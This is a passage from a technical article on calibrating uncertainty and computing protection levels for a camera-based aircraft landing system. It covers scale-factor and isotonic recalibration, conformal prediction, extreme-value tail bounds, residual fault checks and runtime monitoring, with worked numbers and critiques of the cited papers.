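The second and third networks are equally sharp by this measure, and the average of $z^2$ is 1 for both. Only their NLLs differ, by 0.11. This small difference matters a great deal in fog, where the error exceeds the second network's bound of 3.89 m in 19% of images.

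A calibration plot can look good even when the predicted spread is unrelated to the error. In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) construct a case in which the true value is Gaussian and the network predicts a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution with a random scale. They choose the scale's distribution so that the true value divided by the scale follows a standard Cauchy distribution. Every predicted quantile then has the right coverage on average, although the scale contains no information about the individual case.

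Their alternative is to sort the cases by predicted σ, divide them into $N$ groups and compare two numbers within each group: the root of the mean predicted variance (RMV) and the root mean squared error (RMSE). The summary score is

$$\text{ENCE}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|\text{RMV}_j-\text{RMSE}_j|}{\text{RMV}_j}.$$

Random σ values fail this test because the groups with a large σ have no larger errors than the others. A constant σ of the right size still passes, so Levi and colleagues also report how much σ varies between cases. *Calibrated bootstrap for uncertainty quantification in regression models* (2021) similarly plots the typical residual of each group against its predicted σ.

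### When errors are 1.2 times the stated σ

Suppose the landing network's errors are Gaussian but 20% larger than it predicts. A multiplier of 1.645 then reaches only 1.645/1.2 = 1.37 true standard deviations, so the nominal 90% interval covers 83% of cases. The shortfall is relatively much worse for rare misses:

| Stated coverage | Observed coverage | Stated misses | Observed misses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
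| 50% | 42.6% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 83.0% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5.9 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 96.8% | 1 in 100 | 3.2 in 100 | 3.2 |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 1 in 1,000 | 6.1 in 1,000 | 6.1 |
| 99.99999% | 99.9991% | 1 in 10 million | 90 in 10 million | 90 |

The simplest correction multiplies every σ by one number $s$. With the network fixed, the average NLL on the calibration set depends on $s$ through

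$$\log s+\frac{1}{2s^2}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i^2,\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i^2}.$$

The best correction factor $s$ is the root mean square of the standardised errors, which is 1.2 here. Applying it to the foggy image raises the stated σ from 3 m to 3.6 m and the bound from 9.87 m to 11.8 m, which is beyond the operating limit. With 1,000 independent Gaussian cases, the standard error of $s$ is about 2%. An estimate that is 2% too low would raise the miss rate from 1 to about 1.3 in 1,000.

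Levi and colleagues proposed this scaling for regression, but their printed objective has a minus sign before the residual term, so minimising it would drive $s$ to zero. Programmers should use the closed form above, from *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (Laves, Ihler and colleagues, 2021).

Laves and colleagues fitted the factor for three networks on each of four medical tasks. It was between 1.46 and 6.07 for the noise output alone and between 1.26 and 3.98 for the total variance, so all twelve networks' predicted errors were too small. For one network that estimated age from hand images, the nominal 90% interval covered only about 50% of cases. Gaussian errors with that network's factor of 2.54 would give 48% coverage, so the wrong scale explains nearly all of the shortfall. After the correction, the 99% intervals had about 99% coverage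 in every case, although some intervals at lower levels became too wide. The test sets had 600 to 4,000 images, too few for most tasks to firmly test a miss rate of 1 in 1,000.

A single correction factor cannot fix errors in σ that differ between conditions. Suppose the network estimates σ correctly for clear images but gives 2 m in fog, where the true value is 3 m. If 5% of the images are foggy, the factor is only 1.03. The corrected bound in fog is then 6.78 m, and the error exceeds it in about 24 of every 1,000 foggy images. The grouped comparison of Levi and colleagues would reveal the problem, because the group with an estimated σ of 2 m has a typical error of 3 m.

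### Isotonic recalibration

Kuleshov and colleagues correct the stated probabilities instead of σ. For each calibration case, they compute the probability that the network gave to values below the true one. They then fit a function $R$ from stated to observed probabilities using isotonic regression, which never lets $R$ decrease. If only 80% of the true values lie below the stated 95% quantiles, $R$ turns 0.95 into 0.80. The method can correct for skewed or heavy-tailed errors, which a scale factor cannot. In tests on eight small data sets, it reduced the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight and that of Bayesian linear regression on six.

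The function is the same for every image, so foggy images can remain under-covered here too. It is also not constrained by any data beyond the largest error in the calibration data, and a simple version gives larger errors a probability of zero.

Another version applies isotonic regression to the variances, fitting the squared errors as a non-decreasing function of the predicted variance (*Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression*, 2023). This could repair the last example by raising σ from 2 m to 3 m in fog and leaving it unchanged in clear images. But the fitted function is a step function, so many images receive the same σ. A score that groups images by σ then depends on the arbitrary order of the tied images.

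More flexible corrections also need more data. According to *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026), isotonic calibration of a predicted mean is guaranteed only on the sample used to fit it. The variance is the mean of the squared error, so the same limit applies to isotonic calibration of the variance. In Laves and colleagues' smallest task, with 600 calibration images, a small correcting network raised one model's calibration error from 0.11 to 0.36, while the scale factor raised it only to 0.15. Levi and colleagues found that the scale factor worked about as well as isotonic recalibration, so it is sensible to start with the scale factor.

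In Dheur and Ben Taieb's comparison, corrections after training gave better calibration than penalties during training. They attribute this to a guarantee from conformal prediction, and they show that isotonic recalibration of probabilities is a special case of conformal prediction.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction sets the multiplier directly from the calibration errors, without assuming a shape. For an allowed miss rate $\alpha$ and $n$ calibration cases, the steps are:

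1. Compute a score for each case, such as the size of its standardised error, $|y-\mu|/\sigma$.
2. Sort the scores and take number $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $q$.
3. For a new image, use the interval $\mu\pm q\sigma$.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent cases from one unchanging source satisfy it. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the sorted list, so it lies at or below place $k$ with probability at least $k/(n+1)$. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, state the result as

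$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{covered})\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper limit requires that no two scores are equal. The guarantee holds for any error distribution and any network, however bad. A bad network simply gets wide intervals.

At a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the method needs at least 999 cases to give a finite bound. With 999 cases, $k$ is 999 and $q$ is the largest score. With 998, $k$ is still 999, but there is no 999th score, so the bound is infinite. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) state in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that, in general, the bound is infinite whenever $\alpha$ is below $1/(n+1)$.

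A bound set by one extreme case also varies a lot between calibration sets. If the standardised errors are Gaussian with the right scale, the largest of 999 lies between 2.97 and 4.05 in nine out of ten sets. For a foggy image with a σ of 3 m, the bound could therefore be from 8.9 m to 12.1 m, so whether the system accepts the image could depend on chance alone.

Exchangeability fails if the team calibrates on summer landings and applies the bound in winter. It also fails if the team treats 1,020 frames from 17 approaches as 1,020 separate cases. The team can fix the second problem by drawing one random frame from each approach, which gives a guarantee for a random frame from a new approach. It can also use the largest score in each approach, which gives a guarantee for a whole landing. Both methods need at least 999 approaches for a finite bound at a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. With one score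 from each of the 60 heat-flux sources, the lowest miss rate with a finite bound would be 1 in 61.

### Conformalised quantile regression

Romano and colleagues apply the same idea to a network trained with the pinball loss to output a lower quantile $q_{\text{lo}}$ and an upper quantile $q_{\text{hi}}$. The score is

$$E=\max(q_{\text{lo}}-y,\;y-q_{\text{hi}}),$$

which is the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval, or a negative number if it falls inside. The program chooses $Q$ from the sorted scores as before and moves both ends outwards by $Q$. If the predicted interval runs from −5 m to 7 m and $Q$ is 1.5 m, the corrected interval runs from −6.5 m to 8.5 m. A negative $Q$ narrows intervals that were too wide.

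In their simulation with uneven noise and outliers, all three methods covered between 91% and 92% of cases, against a target of 90%. The average width was 2.91 for constant-width intervals, 2.86 for intervals scaled by an estimate of the spread, and 1.99 for conformalised quantile regression. The comparison used random forests, so the ranking may differ for neural networks.

The correction adds the same number of metres to every interval. If the network underestimates the quantiles only in fog, the correction also widens the intervals for clear images. Multiplying σ by a constant factor instead keeps the correction small where σ is small.

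The coverage guarantee does not depend on which quantile levels the network learned. The landing network could therefore learn the 5% and 95% quantiles, for which it has plenty of examples, and the calibration correction could widen the interval to 99.9% coverage. Romano and colleagues also describe a version that corrects each end of the interval separately and guarantees the miss rate on each side, which would suit a runway with an obstacle on only one side.

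### Average coverage and coverage in fog

Conformal prediction guarantees average coverage, over all the images the system encounters. If 5% of images are foggy and all the misses occur in fog, then

$$0.05\times r_{\text{fog}}=0.001,\qquad r_{\text{fog}}=0.02,$$

so an overall rate of 1 in 1,000 hides a rate of 1 in 50 in fog. A constant bound does exactly this in the earlier example, where the true standard deviation is 1 m in clear air and 3 m in fog. With many calibration cases, conformal prediction would set the bound at 6.98 m, which the error practically never exceeds in clear air and exceeds in 2% of foggy images.

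Conditional coverage means the right miss rate for every possible input. Hulsman (2022) notes in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* that finite intervals cannot guarantee this in regression without further assumptions. The team sees each image at most once, so without such assumptions it cannot use its data to rule out that a particular image has far larger errors than similar images.

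The team can get a guarantee for a whole condition, such as fog, by calibrating it separately with at least 999 foggy approaches. This works because the conformal argument holds for any distribution, including that of foggy images alone. Finding that many foggy approaches by random collection would take about 20,000 approaches. The team has to define the groups before it looks at the errors, and the system has to recognise the group during use. If a visibility sensor makes that decision, the guarantee covers only the images that the sensor classes as foggy. Dividing the data by four kinds of weather and three kinds of runway would require at least 999 approaches in each of twelve groups.

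More calibration data alone does not turn average coverage into conditional coverage, because it only makes the estimate of a single correction more precise. Pasche and colleagues point out that how close the intervals come to conditional coverage depends on the network. *Model-Free Kernel Conformal Depth Measures Algorithm for Uncertainty Quantification in Regression Models* (2025) reports simulations that fit this explanation. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 3,000 cases reduced the conditional-coverage error of conformalised quantile regression only from 0.454 to 0.453 in one setting at the 80% level, and from 0.0211 to 0.0194 in another. The first two errors are puzzlingly large. If average coverage is 80%, the mean squared gap between actual and intended coverage cannot exceed 0.16, so either the intervals missed their average target or the paper measures the error on some other scale.

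### How many cases a rare-miss claim needs

The conformal guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. The team has only one set, so its bound may have a higher miss rate than the guarantee states. Pasche and colleagues give the distribution of true coverage across calibration sets, assuming no tied scores. If the bound is the largest of $n$ scores, the probability that its true miss rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 is $0.999^n$. This is 37% for $n$ = 999 and first falls below 5% at $n$ = 2,995. Hulsman calls an interval whose coverage holds with a stated confidence a tolerance region.

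The same calculation gives the size of a test for a bound that the team has already fixed. If the true miss rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no miss in 2,995 independent cases would be just under 5%. A clean result therefore supports "below 1 in 1,000" at 95% confidence. A stricter claim, or a test with misses in it, needs more cases:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | No miss | One miss | Two misses |
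|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |
| Below 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | about 47 million | about 63 million |

The middle row matches an example from Sicking and colleagues, in which a factory requires that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its products leave with a defect. A fleet that recorded 1,000 independent approaches a day would need 82 years to complete the test in the last row. The team has to choose the size of the test in advance, because extending it after each miss until the result is acceptable would invalidate the stated confidence.

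A system that only just meets its requirement will usually fail such a test. A system has a 90% chance of no misses in 2,995 cases only if its true miss rate is about 1 in 28,000 or lower. The designers therefore need either a wide margin or a larger test that allows a few misses.

### Beyond the largest observed error

Checking a Gaussian at a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 does not justify using its multiplier of 5.33 for 1 in 10 million, even with the scale factor applied, because that factor depends mainly on ordinary errors. If the errors follow the Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, the true miss rate at 5.33 standard deviations is 1.7 in 1,000, about 17,000 times the stated rate.

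A test with 2,995 cases would probably reveal a tail that heavy, but would probably miss a rarer fault. Suppose the errors are Gaussian except that 1 image in 100,000 leads the network to mistake a taxiway for the runway. The test has a 97% chance of containing no such image, even though the true miss rate is 100 times the stated one. In *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) make the general point that there is no information where there are no data, so any guarantee there needs additional assumptions.

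Extreme value theory supplies a weaker assumption than a Gaussian. For most familiar distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. If a share $p_u$ of the scores lies above $u$, the score with a miss rate of $p$ is

$$q_p=u+\frac{b}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p_u}{p}\right)^{\xi}-1\right].$$

The scale $b$ and the shape $\xi$ are estimated from the scores above the threshold. The tail is heavy when $\xi$ is positive and exponential when $\xi$ is zero. When $\xi$ is negative, the tail ends at some largest error.

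Suppose the team has 10,000 independent calibration cases, of which 100 have a standardised error above 2.6, and the estimated scale is 0.4. The multiplier then depends on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Multiplier at 1 in 1,000 | Multiplier at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 20.6 |

With 100 scores above the threshold, the standard error of the shape is about 0.1, so it is hard to distinguish neighbouring rows from the data. This makes little difference at 1 in 1,000, where the model smooths out random variation in the few largest errors. At 1 in 10 million, the uncertainty makes the multiplier nearly useless. A lower threshold would include more scores and reduce the random error, but the Pareto approximation is less accurate there.

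Pasche and colleagues combine this model with conformal prediction to obtain finite bounds where the ordinary method gives infinite ones. Because the estimated quantile may be too low, they use the upper end of a confidence interval for it. For a total miss rate of $\alpha$, one choice is the quantile with a miss rate of $\alpha/2$ and an interval that fails with probability $\alpha/2$. For a total miss rate of 1 in 1,000, this means a 99.95% confidence interval for the 99.95% quantile. The coverage guarantee holds only if the confidence interval is correct, which requires the Pareto approximation to hold. They say that the profile likelihood method, which tests how well each candidate quantile fits the data, usually gives the most cautious interval, and they warn that resampling the data may not be cautious enough.

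A tail model also assumes that the largest errors arise in the same way as the moderately large ones. This may be true of errors caused by fog, but it is not true of mistaking a taxiway for the runway, because a hundred moderate fog errors can't be used to estimate how often the network makes that mistake.

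## Comparing the bound with the operating limit during use

During a landing nobody knows the true error, so the system acts on the bound. For each new image, it computes the protection level and compares it with the operating limit of 10 m. If the protection level is at most 10 m, the landing continues using the position estimated from the camera. If it is larger, the system withdraws that position and relies on other instruments or hands over to the pilot. With Gaussian errors and a corrected σ of 2 m, the protection level is 6.6 m, so the landing continues. With a σ of 3.5 m, it is 11.5 m, so the system withdraws the position.

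In *Beyond Dead Reckoning*, Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues (2026) propose a version with three states for vehicles in road tunnels, where satellite positioning fails. The state is nominal if the protection level is within the limit and all other checks pass. It is degraded if the protection level exceeds the limit or the sensors can observe too little. It is fallback if the vehicle's identity, the timing or the bound itself is invalid. The last two states call for different responses. A pilot can still use a valid bound of 12 m to judge roughly where the aircraft is, but cannot do so with a bound computed from an image several seconds old. The researchers therefore attach a time stamp and a period of validity to every position.

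The system also needs a rule for when to resume using the camera's position. If the protection level hovers around 10 m, a simple comparison would switch that position on and off from one image to the next. The tunnel design uses a returning satellite signal only after several consecutive readings agree with the predicted position, and the landing system could use a similar delay.

### Six possible outcomes

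The true error can lie below, between or above the protection level and the limit, which gives six cases:

| True error | Protection level | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 7 m | Continue | Correct |
| 8 m | 7 m | Continue | The bound failed, but the error is tolerable |
| **12 m** | **7 m** | **Continue** | **Dangerous: the error is above the limit and nobody knows** |
| 4 m | 13 m | Withdraw | Costly: the position was good enough |
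| 12 m | 13 m | Withdraw | Correct |
| 15 m | 13 m | Withdraw | The bound failed, but the system had already withdrawn the position |

Navigation engineers call the dangerous case hazardous misleading information. Yan and colleagues point out that one such event without a timely warning calls for an investigation but does not prove that the risk is too high, because an allowed rate above zero permits some events.

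A withdrawn position is very often accurate enough to use, even when every σ is correct. At a σ of 3.1 m, the protection level is 10.2 m and the system withdraws the position, although the error exceeds the 10 m limit in only about 1.3 of 1,000 such images. At a σ of 5 m, the error is still within the limit in 95% of cases. A needless withdrawal is therefore not evidence that the estimate is faulty. Designers can reduce the number of needless withdrawals only by making the errors smaller or the σ more informative.

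The dangerous case should be rarer than the allowed 1 in 1,000 images, because most accepted images have a protection level well below the limit. At a σ of 2 m, an error above 10 m is more than five standard deviations and occurs about 6 times in 10 million. Nearly all the risk comes from images just inside the limit and from images whose σ is wrong.

### From four corners to one position

Valentin and colleagues' network returns eight pixel coordinates instead of a position, so the program has to convert the coordinates' variances into metres.

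The network divides a cropped image of the runway into a coarse grid and gives each grid cell a score for each corner. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the predicted corner is the weighted average of the cell positions, so it can lie between cells. A separate linear layer returns a horizontal and a vertical standard deviation for each corner.

The geometric solver then fits the aircraft's position and orientation to these corners. It minimises the sum of the squared misfits in pixels, each divided by its predicted variance, so an uncertain corner counts less. Suppose two corners put the aircraft 3 m and 6 m from the centreline, with standard deviations of 1 m and 2 m. The weighted estimate is

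$$\frac{3/1^2+6/2^2}{1/1^2+1/2^2}=3.6\text{ m},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{1/1^2+1/2^2}}=0.89\text{ m}.$$

A plain average would give 4.5 m, with a standard deviation of 1.12 m.

For the full problem, Bruvik and colleagues use the matrix form of the same calculation. Let $H$ hold the number of pixels by which each corner coordinate moves when the aircraft moves one metre or turns by one unit of angle, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the pixel errors. The covariance of the position and orientation is approximately

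$$\Sigma_{\text{pose}}=(H^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}H)^{-1}.$$

The σ in the bound is the square root of the covariance matrix's sideways entry. In the simulated camera, one pixel corresponds to about 0.27 m sideways at a distance of 2 km. But turning the aircraft by 0.1 degrees moves the runway threshold in the image about as far as a 3.5 m sideways shift does. If the program also has to estimate orientation from the image, it can hardly distinguish the two movements. This explains why the protection levels in the simulations were so much larger without another instrument for orientation.

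### Pixel errors on LARD

Valentin and colleagues tested their network on LARD, a collection of runway images from landing approaches. They compared their output layer with an ordinary fully connected one on three standard image networks:

| Image network | Mean pixel error, weighted average of grid cells | Mean pixel error, fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.80 | 1.46 |
| ResNet50 | 0.65 | 2.50 |
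| EfficientNet B5 | 0.50 | 10.59 |

All the models ran at 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop. The paper reports 10,093 training and 1,261 validation images, which doesn't match the random 80/20 split it describes elsewhere. A random split can also put images of the same runway in both sets.

The errors apply to 224-by-224-pixel crops that the researchers made around the runway's known location. An aircraft would first need a detector to find the runway. When the runway was too large for the crop, the researchers repeatedly halved the image's resolution, so an error of 0.8 pixels in the crop could be 1.6 pixels or more in the camera image. The program has to scale σ by the same factor before fitting the position.

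The typical predicted standard deviation, σ, was about 1 pixel, and the calibration plot was close to the diagonal. For safety-critical use, Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing every σ by about 20%, which would fully calibrate the network on the validation set. Calibration could be worse on new runways, because the correction was derived and checked on the same images.

### Do the corners fit together?

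A predicted σ gives little protection when the network puts a corner in entirely the wrong place. Valentin and colleagues therefore adapt a check that satellite receivers use to find a faulty signal. The check compares redundant measurements with each other and does not need the true position.

Four corners supply eight coordinates, and the position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom. After the fit, the program projects the known corners back into the image and calculates

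$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left(\frac{\text{misfit}_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 .$$

If the errors are independent and Gaussian with the stated σ, $s$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the probability that it exceeds a threshold $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$. For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 images, the threshold is $2\ln 1{,}000=13.8$.

The network once placed the far end of a runway 184 m too close. No aircraft position makes a runway of the known length look that short while the near corners also fit, so the misfits are large. The researchers simulated the same fault on all the validation images, and the resulting values of $s$ were clearly separate from the normal ones. The test covered only one type and size of fault, so it does not show how small a fault the check can find.

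The check needs all four corners. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* also examines its landing estimates after removing uncertain keypoints, but removing one of four corners leaves only three corners, or six coordinates, to fit six unknowns. The fit is then normally exact, so $s$ is zero even if a corner is badly wrong.

### Errors in the printed formulas

An engineer should not copy the paper's formulas without correcting them. The printed loss is

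$$\tfrac12\lVert L^{-1}\mathbf r\rVert^2+\log|\Sigma|,$$

which lacks the ½ before the log term. As shown earlier, this makes every σ too small by a factor of √2. The network would then need a correction of about 41%, whereas Valentin and colleagues found 20%, so they probably trained with the right loss and misprinted it.

The pseudocode for the residual check calculates the chi-squared density at $s$ and rejects the image if the density is above a threshold, which reverses the decision. With two degrees of freedom, the density is $\tfrac12e^{-s/2}$, which is 0.18 for a good fit with $s$ = 2 and 0.00004 for a bad one with $s$ = 19. At a threshold of 0.001, the program would reject the good fit and accept the bad one. The text describes the correct method, which is to reject the image if $s$ itself is too large.

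The pseudocode also doesn't weight the corners by their σ when it removes the part of the misfits that a change of position could explain. After a weighted fit with differing σ values, this can increase $s$ but never decrease it, so it causes extra false alarms. Bruvik and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing all the misfits and the matrix $H$ by σ first.

### Widening σ weakens the fault check

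Increasing σ by 20% makes the bound larger and therefore safer. But the residual check divides each misfit by σ, so the same change reduces $s$ by a factor of 1.44. Suppose the sideways σ for an image is 2.5 m and $s$ is 19:

| | Original σ | σ increased by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for 1 miss in 1,000 | 8.2 m | 9.9 m |
| Statistic $s$ | 19 | 13.2 |
| Residual check, threshold 13.8 | Rejects | Passes |
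| Decision | Withdraw | Continue |

A correction meant to make the system more cautious leads it to accept an image that it would otherwise have rejected.

Whether this is a loss depends on whether the original σ was accurate. If it was 20% too small, the check was raising about 8 false alarms per 1,000 images instead of the intended 1, and the correction restores that rate. If the original σ was right, the correction only makes the check miss more faults. For example, the check would miss a fault that adds a misfit of five true standard deviations about 8% of the time with the original σ and 26% of the time with the larger one.

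Valentin and colleagues explain that a σ that is too large makes the check less sensitive. They then contradict this by writing that slight underconfidence, meaning a σ that is slightly too large, keeps the check more sensitive but causes more false alarms.

Designers who are unsure of σ can use a cautious high value for the bound and a cautious low value for the fault check. Or they can keep the larger σ in both places and lower the threshold from 13.8 to 9.6, which rejects the same images as before. Either choice causes more false alarms if the larger σ is correct.

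### Faults that agree with each other

The residual check finds only errors that make the corners inconsistent. Valentin and colleagues note that the check weakens as the corner errors become more correlated, and that perfectly correlated errors can fit a wrong position exactly.

Suppose an airport has two parallel runways of the same size, 200 m apart, and the network detects the wrong one. The four corners still fit together and $s$ is small, but the sideways position is wrong by 200 m. A sharp image would also give a small σ, so the system would continue. A separate source, such as a satellite position accurate to 20 m, could easily reveal the error.

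### A bound that covers undetected faults

Passing the residual check does not rule out a fault, since a moderate one may go unnoticed and still move the position. The second term in Bruvik and colleagues' protection level covers the largest shift that the check could plausibly miss:

$$\text{PL}=k\,\sigma+g\,\bar\lambda .$$

The product $k\sigma$ is the ordinary bound for noise. The slope $g$ is how many metres a fault moves the position per unit of misfit it causes. The misfit size $\bar\lambda$ is where the check misses faults no more often than the risk allowance permits.

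A simpler invented case shows where these numbers come from. Suppose a system averages the readings of three independent sensors, each of which measures the sideways position with a standard deviation of 3 m. The average has a standard deviation of 1.73 m. If one sensor is wrong by 9 m, the average moves by 3 m. The readings then differ from the average by 6, −3 and −3 m, or 2, −1 and −1 standard deviations. The misfit is the square root of the sum of the squares of these last three values, which is 2.45. The slope is 3/2.45, or 1.22 m per unit of misfit.

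Three measurements of one unknown leave two degrees of freedom, the same number as in the four-corner problem. The table shows the calculation for the three sensors, with an assumed fault rate of 1 in 1,000 per sensor, and for the settings in the paper:

| Step | Three invented sensors | Four runway corners |
|---|---|---|
| Risk allowed for noise, and the same again for faults | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
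| Noise multiplier $k$ | 3.48 | 4.56 |
| False-alarm rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Threshold on $s$ | 13.8 | 23.0 |
| Assumed probability that one measurement is faulty | 3 in 1,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Share of faults that the check may miss | 1 in 6 | 1 in 80 |
| Misfit $\bar\lambda$ at which it misses that share | 4.6 | 7.0 |

The program divides the risk allowed for faults by the probability of a fault to find the share of faults that the check is allowed to miss. For the three sensors, the noise term is 6.0 m and the fault term is 5.6 m. The protection level is their sum, 11.6 m, so the system withdraws a position that it would have accepted based on the noise term alone.

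With several unknowns, the slope depends on which corner is faulty and which direction it has moved. For each corner, the method finds the direction that shifts the position most relative to the misfit. It then uses the corner with the largest slope.

Both terms are proportional to the predicted σ, as Bruvik and colleagues prove for noise of constant size. Increasing σ by 20% therefore increases the whole protection level by 20%, including the allowance for faults that the weaker check will miss. This removes the conflict described above, but it also means withdrawing more positions.

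### Results in simulation

The simulated runway was 3 km long and 50 m wide, and the pixel errors were independent. The largest uncertainty was along the runway. When the camera views the runway from straight ahead, flying closer and changing the aircraft's pitch move the runway's corners in the image in almost the same way, so the camera measures distance poorly. At 2 km, the protection level along the runway was over 700 m when the image was also used to estimate orientation, and below 140 m when another instrument supplied the orientation. In the second case, the vertical protection level was about 6 m.

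Adding keypoints along the runway edges reduced the protection level along the runway at 1 km from over 400 m with four keypoints to below 26 m with thirty. In theory, the noise term falls with the square root of the number of keypoints and the fault term somewhat faster, which would explain only a three- to fivefold reduction. Most of the improvement comes from using more than the four corners, which give the check only two degrees of freedom. Real keypoints along one painted edge would share many of their errors, so the gain from thirty of them would be smaller.

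The weakest input is the assumed fault rate of 1 in 10,000 per corner. Raising it to 1 in 1,000 would increase the fault term by only about 15%. But the four-corner check can handle only one faulty corner at a time, so the risk of two or more faults is subtracted from the allowance. Double faults would use 60% of the allowance at 1 in 1,000 per corner and all of it above about 1.3 in 1,000, at which point the method gives no finite protection level.

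This calculation also assumes that faults in different corners are independent, but one mistake can affect two corners at once. The 184 m fault, for example, moved both corners at the far end of the runway. The residual check caught that fault, but the four-corner protection level does not cover two-corner faults in general. The system would need at least five keypoints to monitor them, and a measured rate for faults that occur together.

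### Protection levels on city streets

Gupta and Gao (2021) test protection levels on real images in *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization*. They estimate a car's position by comparing a camera image with a three-dimensional map. One network predicts the error of a proposed position, and another predicts the covariance of that estimate.

To account for the network's own errors, the method repeats the prediction from 24 randomly chosen positions and orientations near the proposed one. The distances between the positions are known, so a reliable network should give consistent answers. The method combines the answers into a mixture of Gaussians, giving less weight to outliers, and finds the distance beyond which only the allowed probability remains. If the answers disagree, the mixture spreads out and the protection level rises.

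They trained the networks on six drives from KITTI, a collection of driving data from Karlsruhe, and tested them on images from another drive. The allowed risk was 1 in 100. The table shows how often the true error exceeded the protection level:

| Direction | Limit | Predicted covariance only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 0.85 m | 5% | 1% |
| Along the road | 1.50 m | 5% | 1% |
| Vertical | 1.47 m | 2% | Below 1% |

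(The paper's text gives 3% for the vertical figure with covariance only.) The predicted covariance was thus too small in every direction, and modestly increasing the bounds corrected for this. The average sideways gap between the bound and the error grew from 0.42 m to 0.49 m. Many of the remaining failures were harmless because the protection level already exceeded the limit, so the system would have withdrawn the position.

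The method did not work when Gupta and Gao lowered the allowed risk below 1 in 100. Either the failure rate did not improve in the same way, or the bounds and false alarms increased sharply. They suggest that their distribution may not describe rare errors accurately. The invented landing system's requirement is ten times stricter than 1 in 100, so this experiment gives no reason to expect that such a mixture would meet it.

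They also name the large number of false alarms as a shortcoming, with rates of 0.47 sideways, 0.40 along the road and 0.14 vertically. The formula for these rates weights false alarms by the number of errors within the limit and correct alarms by the number beyond it, so the rates are not shares of driving time. If 100 of 1,000 errors exceeded the limit, and the system raised 100 correct and 100 false alarms, the formula would give 0.90, although the system would be needlessly unavailable for only 10% of the images. The test deliberately used positions up to 2 m from the true ones, so errors beyond the limits were probably far more common than in ordinary driving.

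### Adding the weather to the estimate

The network may give the same σ for two images although its errors are larger in one of them, for instance because fog hides a detail that the network ignores. A separate sensor can supply the missing information. Suppose held-out tests show that errors exceed the bound in 0.5 of 1,000 clear images and 20 of 1,000 foggy images with the same σ. If a visibility sensor indicates a 30% chance of fog, the expected rate is

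$$0.3\times 20+0.7\times 0.5=6.35\text{ in }1{,}000,$$

and the system should withdraw the position.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) extend this idea to many conditions for a self-parking car. They trace the possible causes of a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, in a fault tree. They then turn the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables, each with a table giving the probability of its values for every combination of its causes. The conditions include rain, fog, snow, lighting, the sun's angle and the car's speed. Other variables describe how completely the training data cover the relevant situations and how much the detector's answers vary when the program switches off random parts of it.

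During use, the car sends its current sensor readings to the network, which returns a confidence score. This score can fall in heavy rain, for example, even if the detector's own uncertainty stays the same.

The study is a demonstration in CARLA, a driving simulator, and reports no error rates for the score. Experts supply the initial probabilities, which simulation data can later refine. Where several causes must occur together, the method multiplies their probabilities, which is wrong for dependent causes such as rain and a wet road.

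The paper also shows rules for the car's permitted conditions that a program learned from simulations, and these rules contradict each other. At 60 km/h in light rain, with the same light and visibility, one rule puts the car outside its permitted conditions and another puts it inside. In heavier rain, one rule permits driving in poor visibility and another forbids it in better visibility. An engineer would have to review such rules before a car could use them.

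A confidence score also has no unit of length, so the landing system cannot compare it with 10 m. The designers could instead use the weather to select a multiplier calibrated for that condition, or to withdraw the position when conditions are outside the operational design domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) lists ranges for a vision-based landing system, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a sideways approach angle of up to 4 degrees. The system should take the distance and angle from another instrument, because a wrong position estimate from the camera could fall within these ranges when the aircraft is outside them.

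*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a method for learning readable rules that describe when a car's perception is unreliable. Engineers can examine the rules before deployment, and the car can then use them to monitor its perception on the road. The rules misclassify some cases, so they cannot replace the bound or the residual check.

### What each monitor has to specify

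A monitor that raises an alarm too late is useless. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks designers to state, for every monitor, the assumption it checks, its signal and update rate, its threshold, the response with a deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the event. Invented entries for the landing system might be:

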